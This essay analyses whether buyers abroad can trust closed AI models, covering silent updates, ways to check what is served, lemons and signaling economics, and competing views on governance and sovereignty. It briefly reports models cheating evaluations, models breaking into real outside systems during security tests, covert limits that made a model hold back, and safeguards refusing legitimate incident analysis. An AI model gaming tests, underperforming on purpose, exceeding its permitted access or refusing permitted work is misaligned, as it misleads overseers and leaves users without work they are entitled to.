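# Whether trust in closed AI models depends on demonstrated governance, transparency and safety practices

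## What buyers of a closed AI model can see and what they must take on trust

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps the weights and code secret and sells only access to it. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds to what a user sends. Most frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time, are closed. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) names OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, as the leading providers. Google sells its Gemini models the same way, as does xAI with Grok. A developer of closed models can also release open ones, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download.

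Many buyers of closed AI models are businesses and governments outside the United States. They cannot look inside the model they are paying for, and the developer is under the legal authority of a government other than their own. Developers offer them published safety policies, test reports and outside reviews. The value of these to a buyer depends on what the buyer could have found out without them.

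### How a closed model reaches the buyer

A customer with hosted access types a question into a website or app, or has a program send it through an API (an interface between programs). The text goes to a server run by the developer or a cloud partner. Software there usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the customer does not see. Filters may block the request, and a router may choose which version of the model handles it. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The customer receives the answer and a label naming the model.

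The developer can change any part of this system at any time without changing the model's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. DeepSeek listed those releases publicly, so an attentive customer could follow them. The paper defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get and that nobody outside the developer hears about.

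A product built on a closed model can get worse even when the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three problems with its programming tool in March and April 2026. First, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. Then a bug affected any session that had been idle for over an hour, making the tool discard the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. Finally, engineers added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies, and one later test found that it lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic had told users about the first change. Users noticed that something was wrong, but the company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic had resolved all three by April 20.

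An open-weight model avoids much of this. Anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. The weights stay the same unless the user changes them, and the user's data can stay in-house. But the user does not get a full account of how the model was made. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models, notes that developers rarely share training data and training code (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). *Beyond Open vs. Closed* points out that experts cannot yet analyse a model as fully as ordinary software, even when its developer publishes everything (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024). A flaw that appears only on rare inputs, including one planted on purpose, can go unnoticed in a downloaded model.

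### Trust, trustworthiness and the five things a buyer relies on

Trust here means a buyer's willingness to rely on a model without full checks, and trustworthiness means whether that reliance is deserved. People can trust too much or too little. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill mentions investors who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and parents who refused a measles vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than the disease. High trust in a company, as measured by a survey, is therefore weak evidence that the company deserves it. People do not need trust where they have proof, a point made in a text from the University of Cambridge. So it matters which of a buyer's concerns can be settled by proof, or at least by a decent check.

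| What the buyer relies on | Check before purchase | Check after purchase | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model performs as described | A trial on the buyer's own tasks | Repeated tests, which catch some changes | Whether the model on the server is the one the developer tested |
| Data stays confidential | Contract terms only | None, unless a leak comes to light | Who reads or copies the text |
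| The model and its safeguards behave safely | Sample tests | Failures in the buyer's own use | Rare behaviour and concealed limits |
| Access continues | Contract terms and past conduct | Only day by day | A future decision to withdraw the service |
| No government secretly shapes or reads the service | The home country's laws | None, unless someone discloses it | Secret orders |

Performance is the easiest of these to check, because a buyer can try the model on real work before signing a contract. This is better evidence than a published score. Developers often report their own scores, and Meinhardt and colleagues cite a finding by the US government's AI testing centre that many leading models perform differently under independent testing.

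Checking a closed model gets harder after purchase, because its answers carry little information about what produced them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed copy, which is cheaper to run. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, although earlier work had used the same setup to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. These experiments used open-weight models, so the researchers had a genuine copy for comparison. Customers of a closed model have no such copy and can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

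That comparison can be very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months, each time requesting one token and the probabilities of the most likely candidates. They compared averages across adjacent 24-request windows and flagged a change when the gap was large both in absolute terms and relative to that service's usual fluctuations. They estimated the cost at 14 cents a year per model at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them on the 19 OpenAI services they watched. All but three of the 37 were on open-weight models hosted by other companies, so customers who rent an open-weight model lose some of the stability of running their own copy.

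The method needs an API that returns probabilities, and according to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's did not in March 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only outputs, using prompts whose answers shift when the model changes even slightly. But this kind of check cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show that the model being served is the one the developer tested for safety. Of the nine developers whose public documents Abraham and Bucknall examined, seven published numerical safety results, but none of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model on the server was the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall also found that Replicate, a hosting company, gives each deployment a fingerprint computed from its contents, so the obstacle does not seem to be technical.

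Confidentiality is much harder for the buyer to check. The server needs readable text to compute an answer, so with ordinary hosted access, whoever runs the server receives that text. A buyer can negotiate how long the developer keeps the text and whether the developer may train on it. But the buyer can't see whether the text has been copied, so several years without a known leak are only weak evidence that nobody has looked at it.

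Buyers can test a model's safety to some extent by trying awkward requests, but the worst behaviour may be rare or may depend on conditions that a trial does not reproduce. Developers have far better records than any customer and still miss things. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It reported that its first search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, dating from January. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which no buyer could have done.

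Safeguards can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI models in July 2026, it first tried Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face made progress with a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Brookings. Hugging Face could see those refusals, but a developer can also limit a model without telling customers. In June 2026 Anthropic had retreated from covert limits on what its Claude Fable 5 model would do, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that by November the company was denying new complaints.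 The denial may well be accurate, but a customer who gets a poor answer has no good way to tell whether the model cannot do the task or its developer has told it to hold back. Once a developer has used hidden limits, its denials are also harder to believe.

Buyers cannot verify in advance that they will keep access to a closed model. Developers routinely retire old models and sometimes cut off a particular customer. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access in July 2025, citing its terms of service. A developer's home government can also force it to cut off access. In June 2026, a US order barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led to the suspension of both models. People who worry about AI sovereignty, a country's ability to keep using and governing AI without another country's permission, have this kind of event in mind.

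A buyer can study the surveillance laws of the developer's home country but cannot check whether a government secretly reads the traffic or shapes the answers. One way to shape answers is to change the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the social network X received a version with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. No government was involved, but a government could order changes to the same hidden text, and a customer would probably never notice if the effect were subtle.

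### What hidden quality does to a market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gave economists a standard account of markets in which only the seller knows the quality of what is for sale. The article is about used cars ("lemons" are bad ones), and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) described it as perhaps the most important in its field.

Suppose half the AI services on sale are careful and half are careless, and buyers cannot tell which is which. A careful service is worth $100 a month to a buyer and costs $80 to provide, because its seller pays for testing and security. A careless one is worth $40 and costs $30. If buyers could see the difference, both kinds would sell, at different prices. Since they cannot, a sensible buyer offers at most the average value, $70. At that price, careful sellers would lose $10 a month on each customer, so they leave the market. Once buyers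 realize that only careless services remain, they offer at most $40. Nobody sells a careful service, even though many buyers would have paid $90 for one.

If a share *q* of the services is careful, the average value is 40 + 60*q* dollars, which covers the careful seller's $80 only when *q* is at least two-thirds. A careful developer can therefore fail because too few other developers are careful.

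The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own version, where no car sells at any price even though every car is worth more to the buyers than to its owner. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. At any price *p* in this range, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at three-quarters of *p*, so they won't pay *p*.

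Real markets survive because sellers find ways to make quality believable. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences. Later economists added signals, which are actions that a careless seller would not find worth copying. Brand names should help a good deal in AI, where the sellers are few and famous and customers who feel cheated can stop paying. But customers punish only what they find out about. They notice when a model writes bad code, but a developer can mishandle data without losing business until this becomes public.

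AI developers also differ from used-car sellers in what they know about their product, which I think the lemons story tends to obscure. Akerlof's seller knows exactly how good the car is, but an AI developer that overlooks incidents in its own records doesn't know exactly how good its model is, and could mislead buyers while being honest with them.

### Well-placed trust and the exporter's interest

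Exporters, whether developers selling abroad or countries promoting such sales, have an interest in more trust. O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, rejects that goal in favour of more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. The distinction matters in practice because a careless seller wants trust just as much as a careful one and has every reason to hide its carelessness by looking responsible.

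Her 2009 lecture adds that the evidence has to be useful to the person deciding. She gives the example of a patient who signs a medical consent form without understanding it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards, is more than two hundred pages long. Specialists can learn a lot from it, but a procurement office that has no specialists may be in roughly the same position as the patient.

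Exporters of closed models also compete with open-weight models, which require less trust from buyers. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers of open-weight models accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Download counts do not show which models ministries or banks run, but a foreign buyer worried about depending on an American server can now download a capable model and keep it. Brookings expects people around the world to adopt the best models regardless of country of origin, unless trade barriers prevent it. If that is right, a closed model's lead in capability may increase its sales abroad more than anything its developer publishes about safety.

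## Three views of what earns a buyer's trust

People who work on AI exports disagree about what earns a foreign buyer's trust. On the governance view, buyers reward a supplier for showing that it is well run. On the control view, they care more about control, since even a well-run supplier can change a model or lose the right to sell it. On the capability view, they choose on capability and price, and start calling a supplier trustworthy once they already depend on it. If the capability view is right, a developer gains little by publishing safety policies or letting inspectors in.

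Suppose a firm gets $100 of value a month from a closed model, after fees, and would get $80 from an open-weight model on its own machines. Renting the closed model leaves it $20 a month better off. But suddenly losing access would cost the firm $1,000 in interrupted work and rebuilding. If there is a 2% chance of that each month, the expected loss is $20 a month, which cancels the advantage of renting.

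On the capability view, the firm will decide based on the $20 it can see and give little thought to the 2%. On the governance view, a developer can lower the 2%, or the firm's estimate of it, by showing how it runs its business. On the control view, too much of the 2% depends on people the developer can't vouch for. The same calculation applies to a data leak or a hidden change to the model.

### Governance that buyers can see

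In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Cameron Kerry (2026) draws on experience to argue for the governance view. He was acting US secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files on surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). An early report wrongly claimed that the agency was tapping directly into the servers of American internet companies. President Obama then reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Customers abroad started looking for European providers and data centres, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a "European internet".

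Kerry sees AI heading the same way. The US government wants other countries to buy American chips, data centres and models as a package. Those countries have sound reasons to want their own control, such as secure supply chains, but Kerry thinks distrust of American technology, companies and government is a leading factor. If distrust drives buyers away and openness backed by law reduces it, an exporter that wants the sales has to provide both the openness and the legal backing. He concludes that the export strategy "cannot succeed without trust".

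Kerry cites the response to Snowden's disclosures as evidence that openness helps. The Obama administration declassified a large amount of material, appointed independent experts to review intelligence collection and added safeguards to foreign surveillance. Companies published reports showing they had received a modest number of intelligence requests. For AI, Kerry wants Congress to require reviews of the leading models, risk assessments, monitoring, privacy protection and a minimum level of disclosure. So a developer's own policy would not be enough for him, because the exporting country must also show that it governs well.

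His critics' best argument comes from the same history. Kerry himself writes that "distrust endured". The Court of Justice of the European Union has twice struck down the arrangements for transferring data from Europe to the US, and the current arrangement is now before the court. Publishing more about surveillance could not settle a dispute over what American law allowed. Kerry could fairly reply that American companies would have lost more business without the reforms, which may well be true, but one case with nothing to compare it to isn't enough to establish it.

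Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, makes a more commercial argument in *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026. At Council meetings that year, leaders from government, Wall Street, AI developers, universities and civil society asked for "assurances of controllability", meaning that the technology should be reliable, secure, confidential and safe. They wanted these assurances so they could build confidence among their boards, regulators, clients and partners.

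This suggests that good governance can win sales even when the person buying is already satisfied. A bank's head of technology may like a model but still need assurances to show the board or the regulator. A supplier that can provide them gets the contract. Nguyen reports that the participants saw such assurances as a competitive advantage for American AI.

Still, the people at these policy meetings, who included AI developers, were describing what they wanted rather than choosing between contracts. They also named affordability as a key to wider use. Nguyen observes that enterprises continue to explore open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones, for high-stakes decisions, so buyers can evidently want assurance and still go ahead before it exists.

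Trust may also depend on who provides the assurance. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees and the right to publish findings without the companies' editorial control. Nguyen welcomes this but points out that AI companies have in many cases paid these same evaluators for testing and hired away their staff. Nguyen proposes a separate nonprofit that would take the companies' money and fund the evaluators, plus a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that Congress would empower to certify evaluators and enforce standards. Nguyen expects that without independent funding and guaranteed access, the public and US allies will regard the arrangement as illegitimate, however good the companies' intentions.

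A more damaging objection is that developers may be demonstrating the wrong things. In June 2026 Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, held a workshop on what countries want from AI. The resulting memo, Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, reports that safety commitments about catastrophic risks do not resonate strongly in many parts of the world. Governments there worry more about jobs, development and dependence on foreign companies. A ministry that fears losing access to a model will learn nothing about that risk from the developer's policy on biological weapons, however good the policy is.

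Defenders of the governance view can answer that developers should disclose other things, such as how they handle customers' data and how much notice they give before changing a model. These disclosures would be closer to what Nguyen's executives asked for. They would help less with continued access, because the developer may not control it.

### Control over the model

More than two hundred companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, have signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24 and hosted by Microsoft. The signatories want to persuade Washington not to restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the push followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the leading American models.

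The letter's signatories argue that organizations investing in AI want to know they won't be locked into one provider or lose the knowledge they build up over time. They say open weights help guard against both. They also argue that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Many signatories sell the chips, cloud capacity and software that customers need to run an open model, so they have a stake in the outcome. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and signing did not commit them to changing those. The letter argues for having open weights available but does not argue against renting models, since it recommends frontier-scale models for the hardest problems and cheaper specialized ones for everything else.

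Hrant Kostanyan goes further in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Kostanyan heads AI governance at Reflection, which develops open-weight models, competes with the closed labs and signed the letter. The article likens using a closed model to renting and using an open-weight model to owning. Kostanyan argues that a single flaw, outage, price change or regulatory decision at one of a few closed labs would spread to all the businesses built on it. Kostanyan compares this risk to the US corn blight, which spread through a crop with too little variety, and to the worldwide computer outage of 2024, which began at the security company CrowdStrike.

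All of these failures can happen with an honest and careful supplier, so the control view applies to hosted access in general. On this view, a customer with hosted access relies on the developer, and on everyone with power over the developer, for as long as it uses the model. Evidence that they behave well today doesn't guarantee that they will later. A customer that holds the weights can keep using the model whatever they decide. The control view therefore concludes that, for work that must not be interrupted, holding an adequate model is safer than renting an excellent one, even from the best-behaved company.

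Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that an AI can belong to its user only if its weights are open, whereas a closed model is something a company temporarily lets people use. The essay acknowledges a drawback, that nobody can keep an open model away from criminals.

Governments were already thinking about control before the June 2026 cut-off. That February, *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described many countries as hedging against the possibility that the US would change the rules or restrict access. In April, CNAS (2026) reported that countries increasingly saw open weights as the most practical way to avoid dependence on one vendor. After the cut-off, Saif Khan told a CNAS panel that much of the world would probably, "at least on the margin", prefer Chinese open-weight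 models to American frontier models (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the open letter three days after its publication. Axios called his company the most prominent holdout from the campaign, and some people had accused it of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated such a ban. He added that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing for security, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

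Amodei accepted much of the letter, including its claim that open weights give customers greater control. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Kostanyan, like the signatories, thinks defenders gain, and cites the Hugging Face break-in, where an open-weight model did the analysis that closed models had refused to do. Amodei's counterexample is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. It is also very hard to add safeguards to a model that anyone can modify, or to monitor its use, and nobody can recall its weights once they are released.

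He proposes mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He would use the results to determine whether open models are more dangerous. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

For a buyer, Amodei's concession matters more than his objections. He agrees with the signatories that open weights give the buyer control. They disagree about how open weights would affect the victims of attacks, whom a company choosing a supplier mostly isn't thinking about. But his proposal would also affect buyers, because a government that can require a test before a model's release can presumably also stop the release. People who download models would then depend on governments for the next version, even if not for the one they already have.

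Beijing seriously raised that possibility a few months later, on October 16, 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through an API. If China adopts the draft unchanged, foreigners could still use an advanced Chinese model through an API but might no longer be able to run it themselves, the reverse of what the control view recommends.

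In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri sees the draft as a sign that Beijing's long support for open weights may be shifting. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites an earlier hint, a July Reuters report that the Chinese commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. One option was to bar public release. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that the draft shows Beijing could stop the flow of open models, but she thinks it has no plan to do so now.

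So buyers of open weights have a home government to worry about too. The control view still holds in a weaker form. No order from Beijing can delete a model from a server in Nairobi, and a customer that loses only future versions has time to look for a replacement. In the example, the firm with its own copy avoids the $1,000 shock, but its $80 a month gradually falls behind what newer models offer. How much that matters depends on the work. A three-year-old model may still translate documents well, but a security team facing attackers with the latest models could fall behind within months.

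### Managed interdependence

A copy of the weights is also useless without hardware to run it on. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares China's open-weight models to the subsidized equipment that Chinese companies once used to enter foreign telephone networks. In this account, the free weights attract customers, who then come to depend on everything around the weights.

In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, written for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly that almost no country can control every layer of the AI stack. The layers they identify are minerals, energy, chips, networks, data centres, data, models and applications. Refining of critical minerals is concentrated in China and advanced chip manufacturing in Taiwan. Chip designs are largely American, much of the memory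 is South Korean, and essential manufacturing equipment comes from the Netherlands and Japan. Even the United States and China lack parts of the stack.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise calls self-sufficiency logistically impossible for most countries, and proposes defining sovereignty as agency, the capacity to make real choices while depending on others. Many governments seem to want more than that. Kerry counts about 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. The Tony Blair Institute calls the urge to build everything at home an instinctive response.

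Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts that it will rely on others and uses alliances and partnerships to reduce the risk. They suggest that a government ask four questions about each layer of the stack. Would a disruption there create a bottleneck for everything else? Could the government improve its position within, say, three to five years? Are there real alternatives to the present supplier? And where reliance on foreigners is unavoidable, could contracts, additional suppliers or a different technical design limit the damage?

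For AI models, the answers to these questions tend to favour spreading the risk. Few countries could build a frontier model in five years, but several companies sell one, and adequate open-weight models exist. A ministry might therefore rent a closed model for its hardest work, write its software so that it can switch to another model, and keep an open-weight model ready. Tanner and colleagues suggest that countries without the resources to develop frontier models adapt open-weight models to local needs and build the capacity to evaluate models independently.

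The earlier example shows why this could work. If a backup cuts the cost of losing access from $1,000 to $100, renting remains worthwhile until the monthly chance of a cut-off reaches 20%, ignoring the cost of the backup. The firm doesn't need to trust its supplier much more than before, because it would lose less if the supplier cut it off.

This is a serious answer to anyone who wants full national control, but less clearly to someone who only wants to hold the weights. Building a chip factory takes years and billions of dollars, whereas copying a file of weights is nearly free, so the model may be the one layer where a buyer can get a lot of control cheaply. A foreign government would also find it much harder to disable chips already in a customer's building than to block the customer's account.

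Partnership can leave the weaker party with little control, too. In 2024, Microsoft made a deal with G42, an AI conglomerate aligned with the government of the United Arab Emirates. Under the deal, the Emirates own the physical infrastructure through G42, and Microsoft operates it. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that this lets an American company make many of the decisions about governance, compliance and security. They also recommend contractual safeguards with cloud providers, but recognize that these have limits under geopolitical stress, when customers would need them most.

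Participants in the Stanford workshop doubted that promises from the US government would do much to reassure other countries at the time. They concluded that, without trust, assurances matter less than each side having leverage over the other. India has data that American companies want and Brazil has energy, but it is unclear what a country with nothing comparable could bargain with. Even a country with leverage may be able to use it only once before its suppliers find alternatives.

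Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and all four benefit when countries keep buying from abroad. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division also fund CEPS. Both institutes say that donations do not influence their findings, and readers can check the main claim about the stack against the location of the factories.

Kerry's part in this work helps explain how he can take sovereignty seriously and still hold the governance view. If no country can do without foreign suppliers, each must choose which to rely on, and the suppliers' conduct is one of the few things it can judge them by.

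### Capability and price

Writers on exports often lean towards the capability view without arguing for it. According to the Stanford memo, the quality of American technology naturally attracts buyers, though unpredictable US policy may counteract this. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, finds it unsurprising that American and European startups are moving to Chinese models that cost less and perform nearly as well. Lauryn Williams warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

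Anton Leicht comes closest to arguing for it in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, an essay he wrote in 2025 while the US government was designing its export programme. He thinks many importing governments misunderstand their own needs. They ask for sovereignty, by which they often mean chips under their own control. But chips become obsolete and the countries still depend on foreign models, so, he writes, "you can't actually buy sovereignty".

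He argues that these governments will eventually want useful capability that suits their economies. A seller that provides it early gains a lasting advantage, because customers build their systems around its products and their use helps improve those products. He therefore urges the US to speed up good deals and subsidize them. Disclosure and safety testing play little part in his argument.

The case is stronger because buyers can check price and performance far more easily than a developer's care with data. People under pressure to choose tend to rely on what they can compare. Once they have chosen, switching gets more expensive every month as staff learn the product and engineers build on it.

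The manager who signed the contract also has good reason to defend the supplier. A survey could then find that a developer's customers trust it far more than other people do, even if trust had not led to any sales. The governance view predicts the same result, so evidence that trusted companies have more customers does little to decide between the two views.

Leicht himself doesn't claim that trust only follows the purchase. He advises giving importers some real freedom, perhaps by letting them run open models on American hardware, because a sense of sovereignty "might be the most important part of the diplomatic puzzle". He warns that pressing countries to buy could backfire. He also expects many promising negotiations to collapse near completion over political objections. In those cases distrust prevents a sale, so trust matters before the purchase too.

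Part of his forecast is also out of date. He thought serious Chinese exports were a few years away because China was short of chips. That may still be right for complete packages that include data centres, but near-frontier Chinese models had reached customers abroad as free downloads by mid-2026.

The capability view and the control view predict the spread of those models equally well, because the models are cheap and also leave control with the user. The fact that many users are in countries whose governments distrust Beijing therefore doesn't favor the capability view over the control view. Wide adoption of a cheap, capable closed model from a developer that buyers distrust would be much stronger evidence for the capability view. It would also help to know how many users of an open Chinese model send their text to the developer's own service, and how many run the model themselves or rent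 it from a host they trust more.

Another objection is that trust may work as an entry requirement. Suppose a hospital's lawyers reject five of eight suppliers over data protection, and the hospital then picks the cheapest of the remaining three. Someone who studied only the final choice would conclude that the hospital chose on price alone. Nguyen's executives, who have boards and regulators to satisfy, could easily be choosing suppliers the same way. A defender of the capability view can reply that such requirements are often paperwork that every large supplier completes. In that case, they keep out small companies but don't help the hospital judge which of the large ones is careful.

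How far capability can override other concerns also depends on how the technology develops. The Stanford memo describes one future in which a few frontier labs pull far ahead and another in which open models stay good enough for most purposes. If the gap in the example grew from $20 a month to $60, the firm would keep renting until the monthly chance of a cut-off passed 6%. If the gap shrank to $5, it would leave at a 0.5% chance. Buyers could therefore seem much more or less concerned about trust from one year to the next, even if their attitude to it hadn't changed.

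### What the disagreement turns on

The argument depends on several matters of fact, including whether disclosures help buyers tell careful developers from careless ones. A safety framework does this only if a careless developer would have written a noticeably different one or visibly failed to follow it. If careful and careless developers publish much the same documents, the governance view has to rely on outside checks. Those checks work only if outsiders can assess a model without holding its weights, using whatever access the developer allows.

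The control view depends more on whether the home government affects buyers' risk more than the developer does. If one government order can undo years of good conduct, a developer's record covers only part of that risk, and perhaps the smaller part. If such orders are rare, short and issued with some warning, the record keeps most of its value, and a buyer with a decent backup can tolerate the remaining risk.

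Buyers may not act on trust at all. If they consider only performance and price, then informative disclosures, competent inspectors and restrained governments would not affect sales. What people say in surveys or at summits is weak evidence of how they buy. Better evidence would come from buyers who paid more or accepted a less capable model to use a supplier they trusted, or who turned down the best offer because they didn't trust the company or the government behind it.

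## Whether published safety policies and disclosures tell buyers anything

Whether a safety policy can distinguish a careful developer from a careless one depends on how hard it would be for the careless one to copy. The economist Michael Spence worked out this reasoning in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a paper about why employers pay more for people with degrees.

In a simple version of Spence's example, some workers produce 2 a year and others produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The stronger workers get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1, but the weaker workers don't because it would cost them 1.5. Employers end up paying all workers what they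 produce.

### When a careless developer will copy a careful one

Let *B* be what a developer gains if buyers trust it. Buyers can use an action to tell careful developers from careless ones only when it costs the careful less than *B* and the careless more than *B*. Buyers learn nothing if it costs both less than *B*, because both will do it, or if it costs both more, because neither will.

Suppose *B* is 100, and that writing and posting a safety policy costs any developer 1. Every developer posts one, so reading two companies' policies doesn't help a buyer tell the companies apart.

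Now suppose a regulator fines developers 500 for false claims and has a probability *p* of catching a careless developer that copies a careful one's policy. Copying then costs the careless developer 1 + 500*p* on average. If *p* is 0.1, the average cost is 51, which is less than the 100 that trust is worth, so the careless developer copies. If *p* is 0.3, the average cost is 151, so it doesn't. Copying stops being worthwhile when *p* is just below 0.2. The careful developer's claims are true, so it pays 1 whatever the value of *p*.

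The fine has to grow with the value of trust. If *B* grew to 1,000, a fine of 500 would not deter even a developer that was certain to be caught. In a fast-growing market, a fixed fine that works one year could be far too small the next.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that the regulator never punishes a careful developer. Careful companies make honest mistakes, as Anthropic did with its overlooked incidents. If a careful developer faced a 20% chance of the same fine for such a mistake, publishing would cost it 101, and it would stop publishing too. A good penalty therefore has to fall on careless developers much more often than on careful ones.

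To tell buyers anything, a safety claim has to be specific enough to be proved false. A company's statement that it takes safety seriously is too vague for a regulator to disprove.

### The documents and the penalties behind them

A safety framework sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework.

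So OpenAI decides for itself when it has sufficiently minimized a risk. A careless developer could adopt the same wording and conclude that its own risks were small without stating anything false. Even if the fine is large, *p* is close to zero for a promise like this.

System cards contain more checkable claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the model's training, its use inside the company, its abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the safeguards against misuse. If a developer reports that a safeguard stops nearly all dangerous requests, outsiders with ordinary access can try to get past it, but they will find it much harder to check what the model could do before the developer added the safeguards.

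A developer can publish a wrong test result in good faith if it doesn't notice that its model cheated. A model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue how much danger its models pose overall and which METR has reviewed.

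Two laws set penalties that apply to some of these policies and disclosures. One is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its framework, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

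That is not much money for these companies. A developer that only just meets the revenue threshold would lose at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for one violation. If a false claim won a single $5 million contract, the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. Fines for several violations could add up, and the publicity might hurt more than the fine, but the statutory penalty is far below the 500 in the example.

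The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them on August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it also applies to giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that is $300 million. This would be at least five times what the company gains from trust, as in the example, only if a false claim were worth no more than $60 million to it. If the claim were worth $100 million, the Commission would need a better than one-in-three chance of catching it to deter the company.

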